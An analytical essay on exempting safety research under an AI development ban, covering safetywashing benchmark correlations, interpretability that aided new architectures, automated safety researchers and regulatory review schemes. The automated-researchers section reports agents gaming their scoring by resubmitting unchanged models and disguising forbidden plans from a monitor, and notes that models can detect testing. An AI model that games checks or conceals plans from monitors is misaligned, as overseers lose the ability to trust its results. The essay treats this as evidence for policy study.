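A pause in AI development only helps if researchers use the time to learn how to build AI safely, so people who want a pause have a strong reason to exempt safety research from it. MIRI's agreement, for example, allows carve-outs from its training limits for safety evaluations. But under a ban, an exemption also gives researchers a strong incentive to label their work "safety research", because that may be one of the few ways to work on frontier models legally.

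Many projects honestly presented as safety work also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed partly by safety researchers, helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. It describes three ways this already happens, even without the threat of prosecution. People tend to treat anything a well-known safety team publishes as safety research. Companies under public pressure report safety scores that rise whenever their models improve. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

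### Measuring the overlap with capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated a weighted sum for each model:

capability score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₂ × score₁₂

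The weights are chosen to spread the models out as much as possible, and statisticians call the resulting score the first principal component. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The team then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team repeated this with training compute for the 21 chat models that had compute estimates. In this table of selected results, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

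| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Everyday moral judgement | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
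| Resisting computer-generated text that unlocks harmful answers | GCG | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, were as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. A laboratory could raise its score on any of these safety benchmarks by training a bigger model, then report the result as safety progress.

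A metric used in safety research can reward general accuracy as well as the safety property it is meant to measure. One such property is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. Suppose model A gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence, while model B gets 90% right and always reports 100%. Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but model B scores better (0.10 compared with 0.25) because it is more accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a metric that isolates calibration error.

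Exempting safety fields by name would therefore work badly. "Adversarial robustness", the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, includes both GCG and an older test, ANLI, whose scores had a 0.82 correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a field did not reliably predict what its benchmarks measured.

### Problems with the correlation test

The correlations depend on which models are compared. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post summarising the paper, shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to compare. The co-author adamk accepted that the results depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks,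 and thought the method made most sense for models trained with similar techniques.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, encountered this problem with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. They compared each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with how often it correctly cleared harmless records. The correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models but only 0.16 among 20. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's headline score correlated with MMLU at 0.76. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models on that score.

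Safety benchmarks with similar names may not measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on the BBQ questions whose answers are in the text, which mostly test reading. Yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

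Some safety scores seem largely separate from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between model quality and safety. This is good evidence that better models aren't automatically safer, but it doesn't show which research a regulator should exempt.

A regulator has to judge individual projects, but the correlation between benchmark scores and capability across models only describes the benchmark. A new architecture that made models both cheaper to train and harder to trick could be presented as progress on GCG, which has a low correlation. A narrow fix for one kind of false answer might be judged on TruthfulQA, which has a high one. A better test would be to apply the method to a fixed model and measure capability before and after.

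### From induction heads to H3

Some safety research would pass even that test and still help people build better models. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) opens with the importance of solving the safety problems of ever larger models. The Anthropic team studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what came after it. For example, if a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" when it next reads "Captain".

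Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, drew on this work to find out why state-space models, the family that later produced Mamba, were worse than transformers at language. They used two small puzzles:

- **Induction head:** the model reads a string of 30 symbols in which a special marker appears once in the middle and again at the end. It has to repeat the symbol that followed the marker the first time.
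- **Associative recall:** the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2".

Two-layer attention models scored 100 out of 100 on both the induction-head and associative-recall puzzles. S4D, an existing state-space model, scored 35.6 on the first and 86.0 on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models lacked the ability to remember what followed a particular token and to compare tokens across a passage.

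"Hungry Hungry Hippos" introduced a new layer, H3, designed to recall earlier tokens and compare tokens across a sequence. In the associative recall puzzle, one part of the layer remembers the previous token. When that token is "a", a multiplication stores the current symbol, "2", in a longer-lasting memory. Another multiplication retrieves the "2" when "a" appears again.

H3 scored 100 and 99.8 on the puzzles, and the improvement carried over to real text. Among models of about 125 million parameters, S4D had a perplexity of 24.9, H3 had 21.0 and a transformer had 20.6. A version of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer. Fu and Dao then helped develop Hyena, the architecture behind the DNA models described earlier, and Mamba's layer is also partly based on H3.

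It is hard to say how much of this depended on the safety research. Associative recall is older than the induction-heads paper, and the team was already working on state-space models. Some interpretability researchers have replied that ideas like this haven't improved the leading models. That reply is weaker now that companies train large models with Mamba layers, although H3's share of the credit is probably small.

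In this case, nobody had to relabel research as safety work. The Anthropic team analysed transformers without proposing a better one, so a before-and-after test would have had nothing to measure. A ban on new architectures could have stopped Fu and colleagues from publishing H3, but a laboratory could still have read the exempted Anthropic paper and designed a similar layer in private.

### Automated safety researchers

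AI systems can now do some safety research themselves, which makes the exemption harder to police. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
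| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it reads |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
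| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored the model.

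The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team also had 28 experienced safety researchers spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers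 closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

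A few small changes would adapt this system for capability research. As with AlphaEvolve, a user could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming. The existing capability check would not prevent this, because it rejects only methods that significantly lower a model's capability. Chen and colleagues have published their code.

A compute limit would not prevent this work either. Training one method for half an hour on an H200 takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming the speed used earlier for an H100. Training all 1,601 methods in the study would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold for reporting a single run under MIRI's agreement.

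A regulator could lock the benchmarks, have outsiders control the scoring program and log every run. These measures would control what the agents aim for, but not how else their discoveries could be used. Nearly all the methods for power seeking, for example, involved training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers also use that technique to make models more helpful, so an improved version could serve either purpose.

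The agents also tried to get around their rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score better by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One agent planned to imitate a benchmark's questions and defend the imitations as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the disguised plans reached the top three, and these agents weren't strongly trying to avoid detection. Agents that tried harder to avoid it could relabel capability research faster than a laboratory's lawyers could.

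The British bill's entry on automated AI research would probably cover this system, despite its purpose.

### Three rules for the exemption

The simplest rule would exempt everything that researchers call safety work. Hardly anyone proposes this as law, but it is closest to the view of interpretability researchers who think barriers to publishing would do more harm than an occasional gain in capability. The rule would protect unusual ideas and small groups, but it would also let a frontier laboratory exempt a new optimizer by promising that it makes models more predictable. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rise as models improve, so the laboratory could produce data to support its claim.

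Another rule would exempt only work that passes a test. Ren and colleagues come closest to proposing this. They want new safety benchmarks to be published with their capability correlations, and they want developers to claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than capability alone would explain. But they recommend this as good scientific practice, and a legal test would have to detect small capability gains. If a model answers half the questions on a 1,000-question exam correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a method that added 2 points would usually look harmless. Five such methods could together add 10 points. A 10,000-question exam would cut the margin to about 1 point, but it still wouldn't detect a gain that appears only in larger models, or an insight like the one behind H3.

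The third option is to license named groups. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research closed. It favours a voluntary network of researchers at different organisations who promise not to advance capabilities and share their findings with one another. MIRI's carve-outs, by contrast, need official approval, though this covers particular activities and not whole groups. Licensing makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a leak, but it would also write into law the habit of trusting work because a safety team did it. The induction-heads paper and the study of automated researchers both came from Anthropic, which also sells frontier models, so the groups best qualified for a licence may have the most to gain from misusing it. Independent researchers might not get one at all.

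One objection to any strict version of these rules is that it would stop the research a pause is meant to make time for. The objection is especially strong against a correlation test. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to avoid problems that more capable models will solve anyway, which is sensible while models keep improving. Under a ban, models would improve much more slowly, and problems such as false answers might persist unless someone worked on them directly. The test would also count against research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, because scores on the field's usual benchmarks correlate closely with capability.

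Limiting the exemption to work with measurable results would leave out other important research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment includes many vague tasks whose results people can't easily check, and that automated research on them could contain serious errors nobody notices. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to such tasks. A narrow exemption could therefore protect research on problems that agents can already work on while restricting research on those that most need human attention.

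Regulators could instead allow safety research that might raise capability but limit who sees the results, an option MIRI's two tiers don't include. Restricting access would make it harder for a laboratory to turn a safety paper into a better architecture, but it would also leave fewer people to find the paper's mistakes.

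## Advance rulings, review boards and checks on content

Scientists who work near the edge of an exemption often can't tell whether the law covers them. One remedy is an advance ruling, an official decision on whether a rule applies to a project, given before anyone does the work or publishes it. The seismology institute from the earlier example would benefit from one because it wants to invent an architecture that processes a year of ground vibrations at once, and nobody knows yet whether the same design would make language models cheaper to train.

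### One application, from filing to appeal

In both versions of MIRI's draft, the institute can send its question to the Research Controls division, which answers requests from researchers, organizations and governments about what the rules cover. Neither version specifies what an applicant has to submit. A useful submission would include the design, the data, the size of the planned experiments and perhaps the code of a small prototype, since officials can't tell from the phrase "long-sequence seismic model" how the model saves computation.

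Each member government sends a representative to the division. Article VIII doesn't specify how the representatives decide, or whether any of them has to understand machine learning. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can then each veto the decision, even one that permits the work. The veto has no time limit, so the institute could start work and lose its permission months later.

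Officials could decide whether the design advances general cognitive capabilities by asking for the small language-model trial described earlier, or they could guess without a trial. The agreement sets no deadline in either case.

The institute takes a risk by asking. Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the division modify the definition of restricted research in response to a researcher's request, so a question about one seismic model could lead to a new restriction on all architectures for long sequences. The national agency that explains the categories to scientists also punishes those who violate them, and Article IX doesn't promise immunity to people who report their own accidental discoveries.

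It is also unclear whom a favourable ruling would bind. The international division issues the ruling, but the national agency imposes the penalties, and neither article requires the agency to follow the ruling. The head of the technical body could override the ruling for thirty days by making an emergency change to the boundaries.

If the division refuses, Article VIII gives the institute no appeal. The agreement does commit governments to a process for resolving disputes, so the seismologists would have to persuade their own government to raise the earthquake model through that process.

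### Rulings on exports and taxes

Governments already give many advance rulings, and there are standard ways to fill in most of the details missing from MIRI's draft. American exporters can ask the State Department which department controls an item, as Philip Karn did for his book and disk. They can also ask the Commerce Department which entry on its list covers the item. Taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a private letter ruling on a transaction they are planning.

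| | State Department: commodity jurisdiction | Commerce Department: classification | IRS: private letter ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Applicants can ask for faster handling after 45 days | 14 days under the regulations, often longer in practice | Often around six months |
| Publication | A public list of results | None, to protect company information | Full text without names |
| If the applicant disagrees | Two appeals within the department | An appeal within the department | A meeting with officials, after which the applicant can withdraw the request |

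Commerce handles thousands of classifications a year, and the IRS issues about a thousand letter rulings. The two take different amounts of time because they involve different questions. A Commerce official compares a product's specifications with an entry on the control list, while an IRS lawyer must work out how the law applies to a deal that nobody has done yet.

The letter ruling is the best model for settling whom a decision binds. The IRS generally has to honour it for the taxpayer who received it, provided they described the facts accurately and then did what the application described. Other taxpayers can read the ruling but can't cite it as precedent. The standard fee of around $40,000 would be trivial for a frontier laboratory but more than a doctoral student could pay.

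The IRS also refuses to rule on hypothetical questions and on many that depend mainly on facts. The seismologists' question is both kinds. A system that copied the tax rules would therefore answer people who wanted to apply a known method to new data but turn away many of the inventors who most needed an answer.

### Boards that reviewed research

The closest American precedent for reviewing research itself comes from genetics. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. As Scher and colleagues recount, the voluntary guidelines that followed prohibited some experiments outright, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the NIH issued its own guidelines as a condition of funding, and a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on them. University committees handled routine experiments, and only the more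 worrying categories went to national review.

That division of labour would suit AI, because a university committee could clear the cancer clinic's standard methods in an afternoon and send only the seismologists' architecture upwards. The NIH could also relax its rules as scientists gained experience, because geneticists could do a suspect experiment in a sealed laboratory and see whether anything went wrong. By the early 1980s it had exempted most ordinary experiments. Its committee later concentrated on human gene therapy, reviewing proposals in public until the NIH ended those reviews in 2019. But if an AI board allowed a new training method to see what happened, it couldn't recall the method once other people had learned it.

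The National Security Agency's reviews of cryptography are closer in subject. In the summer of 1980, the agency objected to two proposals that Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher, had sent to the National Science Foundation. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the agency had decided that publishing the probable results openly would seriously harm national security. The agency suggested that both men contact it directly about support. It was judging results that didn't exist yet, much as MIRI's division would.

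Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the agency also asked for and received an agreement to review cryptography articles before publication, and compares this with the earlier controls on physicists and biologists. The scheme dates from 1981. Authors could refuse the agency's requests, and by most accounts it made few. That may be why the scheme caused so little trouble, so its record is weak evidence of how a compulsory review backed by prison sentences would work.

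### How many people it would take

An AI review body would have a lot to read. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If every submission began as a project whose authors could ask for a ruling, the staff needed would be

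reviewers = submissions × borderline share × hours per case ÷ 1,800

where 1,800 is roughly the number of hours a full-time employee works in a year. The borderline shares and hours in this table are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline share | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Cases a year | 1,079 | 2,158 | 6,473 |
| Hours per case | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| Full-time reviewers | 5 | 24 | 216 |

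Using three reviewers for each case, the usual minimum at NeurIPS, would raise the middle figure to about 72, which would still be a small agency. The count leaves out unpublished company research, which matters most, and papers that go only to other conferences. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) gives 16,092 submissions for one computer vision conference, 24% more than the year before. Adding the two totals would count some work twice, because authors often send a rejected paper elsewhere. A ban would also shrink the field, perhaps greatly.

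An agency with just enough staff for a year's cases would be slow whenever many applications arrived together, such as before a grant deadline. If all 2,158 cases in the middle column came in at once, 24 reviewers would need the whole year to finish them. The agency would need about 290 reviewers to answer everyone within a month.

Finding qualified people would probably be harder than paying them. In 2021, NeurIPS relied on more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers and took four months to judge 9,122 submissions. A review body would hire from among the researchers whose work the ban restricts. Many of them would need a job, which might make recruitment easier, but some would rule on their former colleagues' projects.

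### How often expert panels disagree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In a larger repeat in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

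These figures make the committees look more consistent than they were, because both rejected most papers. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7%. If each had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of the papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 24 cases the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

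Some of the disagreement concerned papers for which either decision would have been reasonable. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases in which a committee had marked its decision as open to change, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But a ruling system would receive mostly borderline cases, because scientists with plainly legal projects wouldn't ask for a ruling.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the problem to the individual scores. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

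score = quality of paper i + leniency of reviewer j + reviewer j's own opinion of paper i

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Organisers can correct for leniency because a harsh reviewer is harsh on every paper. After that correction, about half of the remaining variation is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

Larger panels should help, since personal opinions partly cancel out. This model predicts a correlation of 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, between the average scores of two panels of three reviewers. The actual correlation between the committees was 0.55, so adding reviewers probably helps less than the model predicts.

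This evidence is only a proxy for how a review body would perform. A conference committee judges whether a paper is interesting and sound enough for one of a limited number of places, whereas a review body would apply a definition. Officials who worked full time, followed written criteria and looked up earlier rulings might be much more consistent than volunteers. On the other hand, NeurIPS reviewers read finished papers, whose authors have no reason to hide what the work is good for.

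Another result from 2021 is closer to a ruling, because reviewers had to decide whether a paper belonged in a category, in this case papers that needed an ethics review. Among the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but still on few papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about which papers to flag, so clearer criteria might reduce it. A flag was also only a referral, and reviewers may have taken less care over it than officials would over a ruling.

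Consistent officials could still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared the scores of 414 accepted papers with the citations each had received and found no significant correlation, though scores did predict citations among rejected papers. The reviewers could recognise weak work but couldn't tell which good papers would become influential. Citations don't measure contributions to AI capability, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, a body that rules on the seismologists' architecture has to make a similar forecast with less information.

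If panels disagreed on 23% of the 2,158 cases in the middle estimate, the legality of about 500 projects a year would depend on which panel reviewed them. An applicant who could resubmit a refused project under a new description would also have a decent chance of getting a more lenient panel. The review body could prevent some of this by keeping all versions of a project together and sending them to the same reviewers.

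### Publication and delay

Published rulings save work because scientists can find a project like their own and see what officials decided. They also make inconsistent decisions easy to spot. In AI, however, a detailed refusal, like a very specific entry on a prohibited list, would show laboratories outside the agreement which method was worth trying. The IRS can protect taxpayers by removing their names from its rulings, but a detailed refusal of an AI project would reveal the method even without names.

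The review body could publish its permissions in full and its refusals only as brief summaries. Scientists would learn of many projects they could safely copy, but little about where the prohibited area began. Laboratories looking for a loophole would read the permissions just as carefully, so the body would need to state clearly the facts on which each permission depended.

Other researchers can't learn from secret decisions, and even the people bound by them may not know who made them or why. Without that information, they can't contest the decisions effectively. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes a group of inventors who received a secrecy order on a patent application in 1978. They asked permission to disclose the invention to a supporter named Olwell, and the Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible for the order. Olwell later learned from government files that the Army's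 representative had advised against secrecy and that the NSA had been behind the order. The inventors' request was getting nowhere, so they went to a reporter at *Science*.

Delay also stops lawful work. Suppose 80% of the 2,158 borderline projects are harmless and each waits three months for an answer. Together, the harmless projects would lose about 430 years of project time each year. The loss would be smaller if researchers worked on something else while they waited, and larger if they abandoned their projects. A student with a three-year grant might well choose a topic that didn't need a ruling, and the agency's statistics would never include the project she avoided.

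A deadline only helps if the law also specifies what happens when officials miss it. The encryption rule of 2000 let most companies start exporting 30 days after they applied for a review. If research projects can go ahead by default in the same way, an agency with a backlog will let some dangerous ones through. But if projects must wait for an answer, the agency can ban work by doing nothing, which is close to what troubled the majority in Bernstein's case. A compromise would allow small experiments after 30 days but hold back publication and large runs until officials had answered.

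### Reading the work itself

A ruling is reliable only if the application describes the research accurately. Scher catalogues 28 ways of verifying compliance, including several that would also let inspectors look at plans, results and code. Most of these would apply to high-risk organisations and researchers, meaning those whose legal work resembles prohibited work or who have the skills and resources to do prohibited work.

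Under pre-registration, these groups would file their research plans before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidents, and he concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. Prohibited work under a registered plan would mean that the authorities had misclassified the plan. Groups would have no such excuse for prohibited work outside a registered plan, because evading registration would itself be a flagrant violation. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review plans this way, and Scher thinks automation could make a review system for AI research much faster than theirs.

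Pre-publication review would come at the end of a project, when there are results to examine. In the seismologists' case, reviewers would have measurements instead of a forecast. But computer scientists often develop their code in public repositories, so readers might have the method months before the paper reached a reviewer. Scher accepts that high-risk groups would have to stop developing code in public.

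His most ambitious check is to have an AI system read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. It would report to inspectors only whether it had found something relevant, such as a new training algorithm, without revealing commercial secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that every piece of code went through the review, and that the AI reviewer was competent, couldn't be tricked and wouldn't sabotage the process. Even a good reviewer would raise false alarms. If a laboratory made 20,000 changes to its code each week and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 20 innocent changes to investigate.

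Code review would defeat the simplest kind of relabelling, because an optimizer performs the same calculations whatever its inventor calls it. It would also reveal what data the program used, but much less about what the program was for.

Such a system could also miss a change of substance. In the earlier example, a laboratory replaced a parameter w with 2v and made an ordinary optimizer take larger steps. A system that compared the optimizer with a library of known ones would find an exact match. To detect the effect, it would have to analyse the whole program or run both versions and compare how they trained.

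Large training runs give inspectors another chance to detect forbidden research. A group that had done such research on a small hidden cluster would eventually want to use its discovery at scale, and most of the chips for that are in monitored buildings. Inspectors there could check the training code for unfamiliar methods, as they would under MIRI's allowlist. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks on his list. Inspectors could also review training data, but he doubts that anyone could easily define a prohibited improvement in data. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, which models may generate it, or the subjects the data covers.

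These checks would also make advance rulings more reliable. An IRS ruling protects only taxpayers who do what they described, and auditors can check that later. Scher's version of an audit trail is a cryptographically signed record of an organisation's code, which the organisation couldn't alter without inspectors noticing. If the seismologists received permission to test their architecture on ground vibrations, inspectors could tell from this record whether they had also tried it on text.

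### Research too small to see

All of this depends on inspectors knowing where the research takes place. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a co-author of MIRI's agreement, estimated how much hardware past innovations had needed. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

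About half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than 8 H100s provide. About half would also have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Scher puts that compute at around 10^21 FLOP. The 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement allows outside monitored buildings could perform that many operations in less than two days.

| Innovation | Total compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
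|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way to keep a network's numbers in range) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO (a way to split a model's parameters, their slopes and the optimizer's stored values among many chips) | Negligible | 51 |

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, so it can't show whether the half that would escape notice is the important half or the trivial one. The transformer may account for most of the efficiency gains up to 2023, yet it took only about as much computation as one H100 does in 28 hours, which suggests that important innovations are not much more likely to be noticed.

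Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of compute. Most methods of this kind are faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors don't have to train a model to prove that the results are as good. A limit on FLOP wouldn't affect them, but a limit on hardware might, because some of them, like ZeRO, are only useful on large clusters and have to be tested on one.

Barnett's figures probably understate what researchers used. They leave out failed experiments, most of the later work that established whether a method held up at scale, post-training, and inventions that companies kept secret. But the published experiments may also have been larger than necessary, and researchers under a ban would have a reason to run smaller ones.

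Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take around 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, which inspectors could hardly miss. But the growth may partly reflect how much equipment laboratories had, in which case it wouldn't show that small experiments had stopped working.

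Scher calls clusters of 8 H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. An undeclared group that owned one wouldn't register a plan or submit its code for review. Inspectors might first learn what the group had discovered from a large training run, or from a model that performed better than its compute should allow. The second sign is unreliable because nobody can predict performance from compute very precisely and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

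Scher therefore expects intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to be more useful for finding hidden projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing would work best against groups large enough to include someone who objects or wants the money, and would be unlikely to expose a mathematician working alone with a few rented chips.
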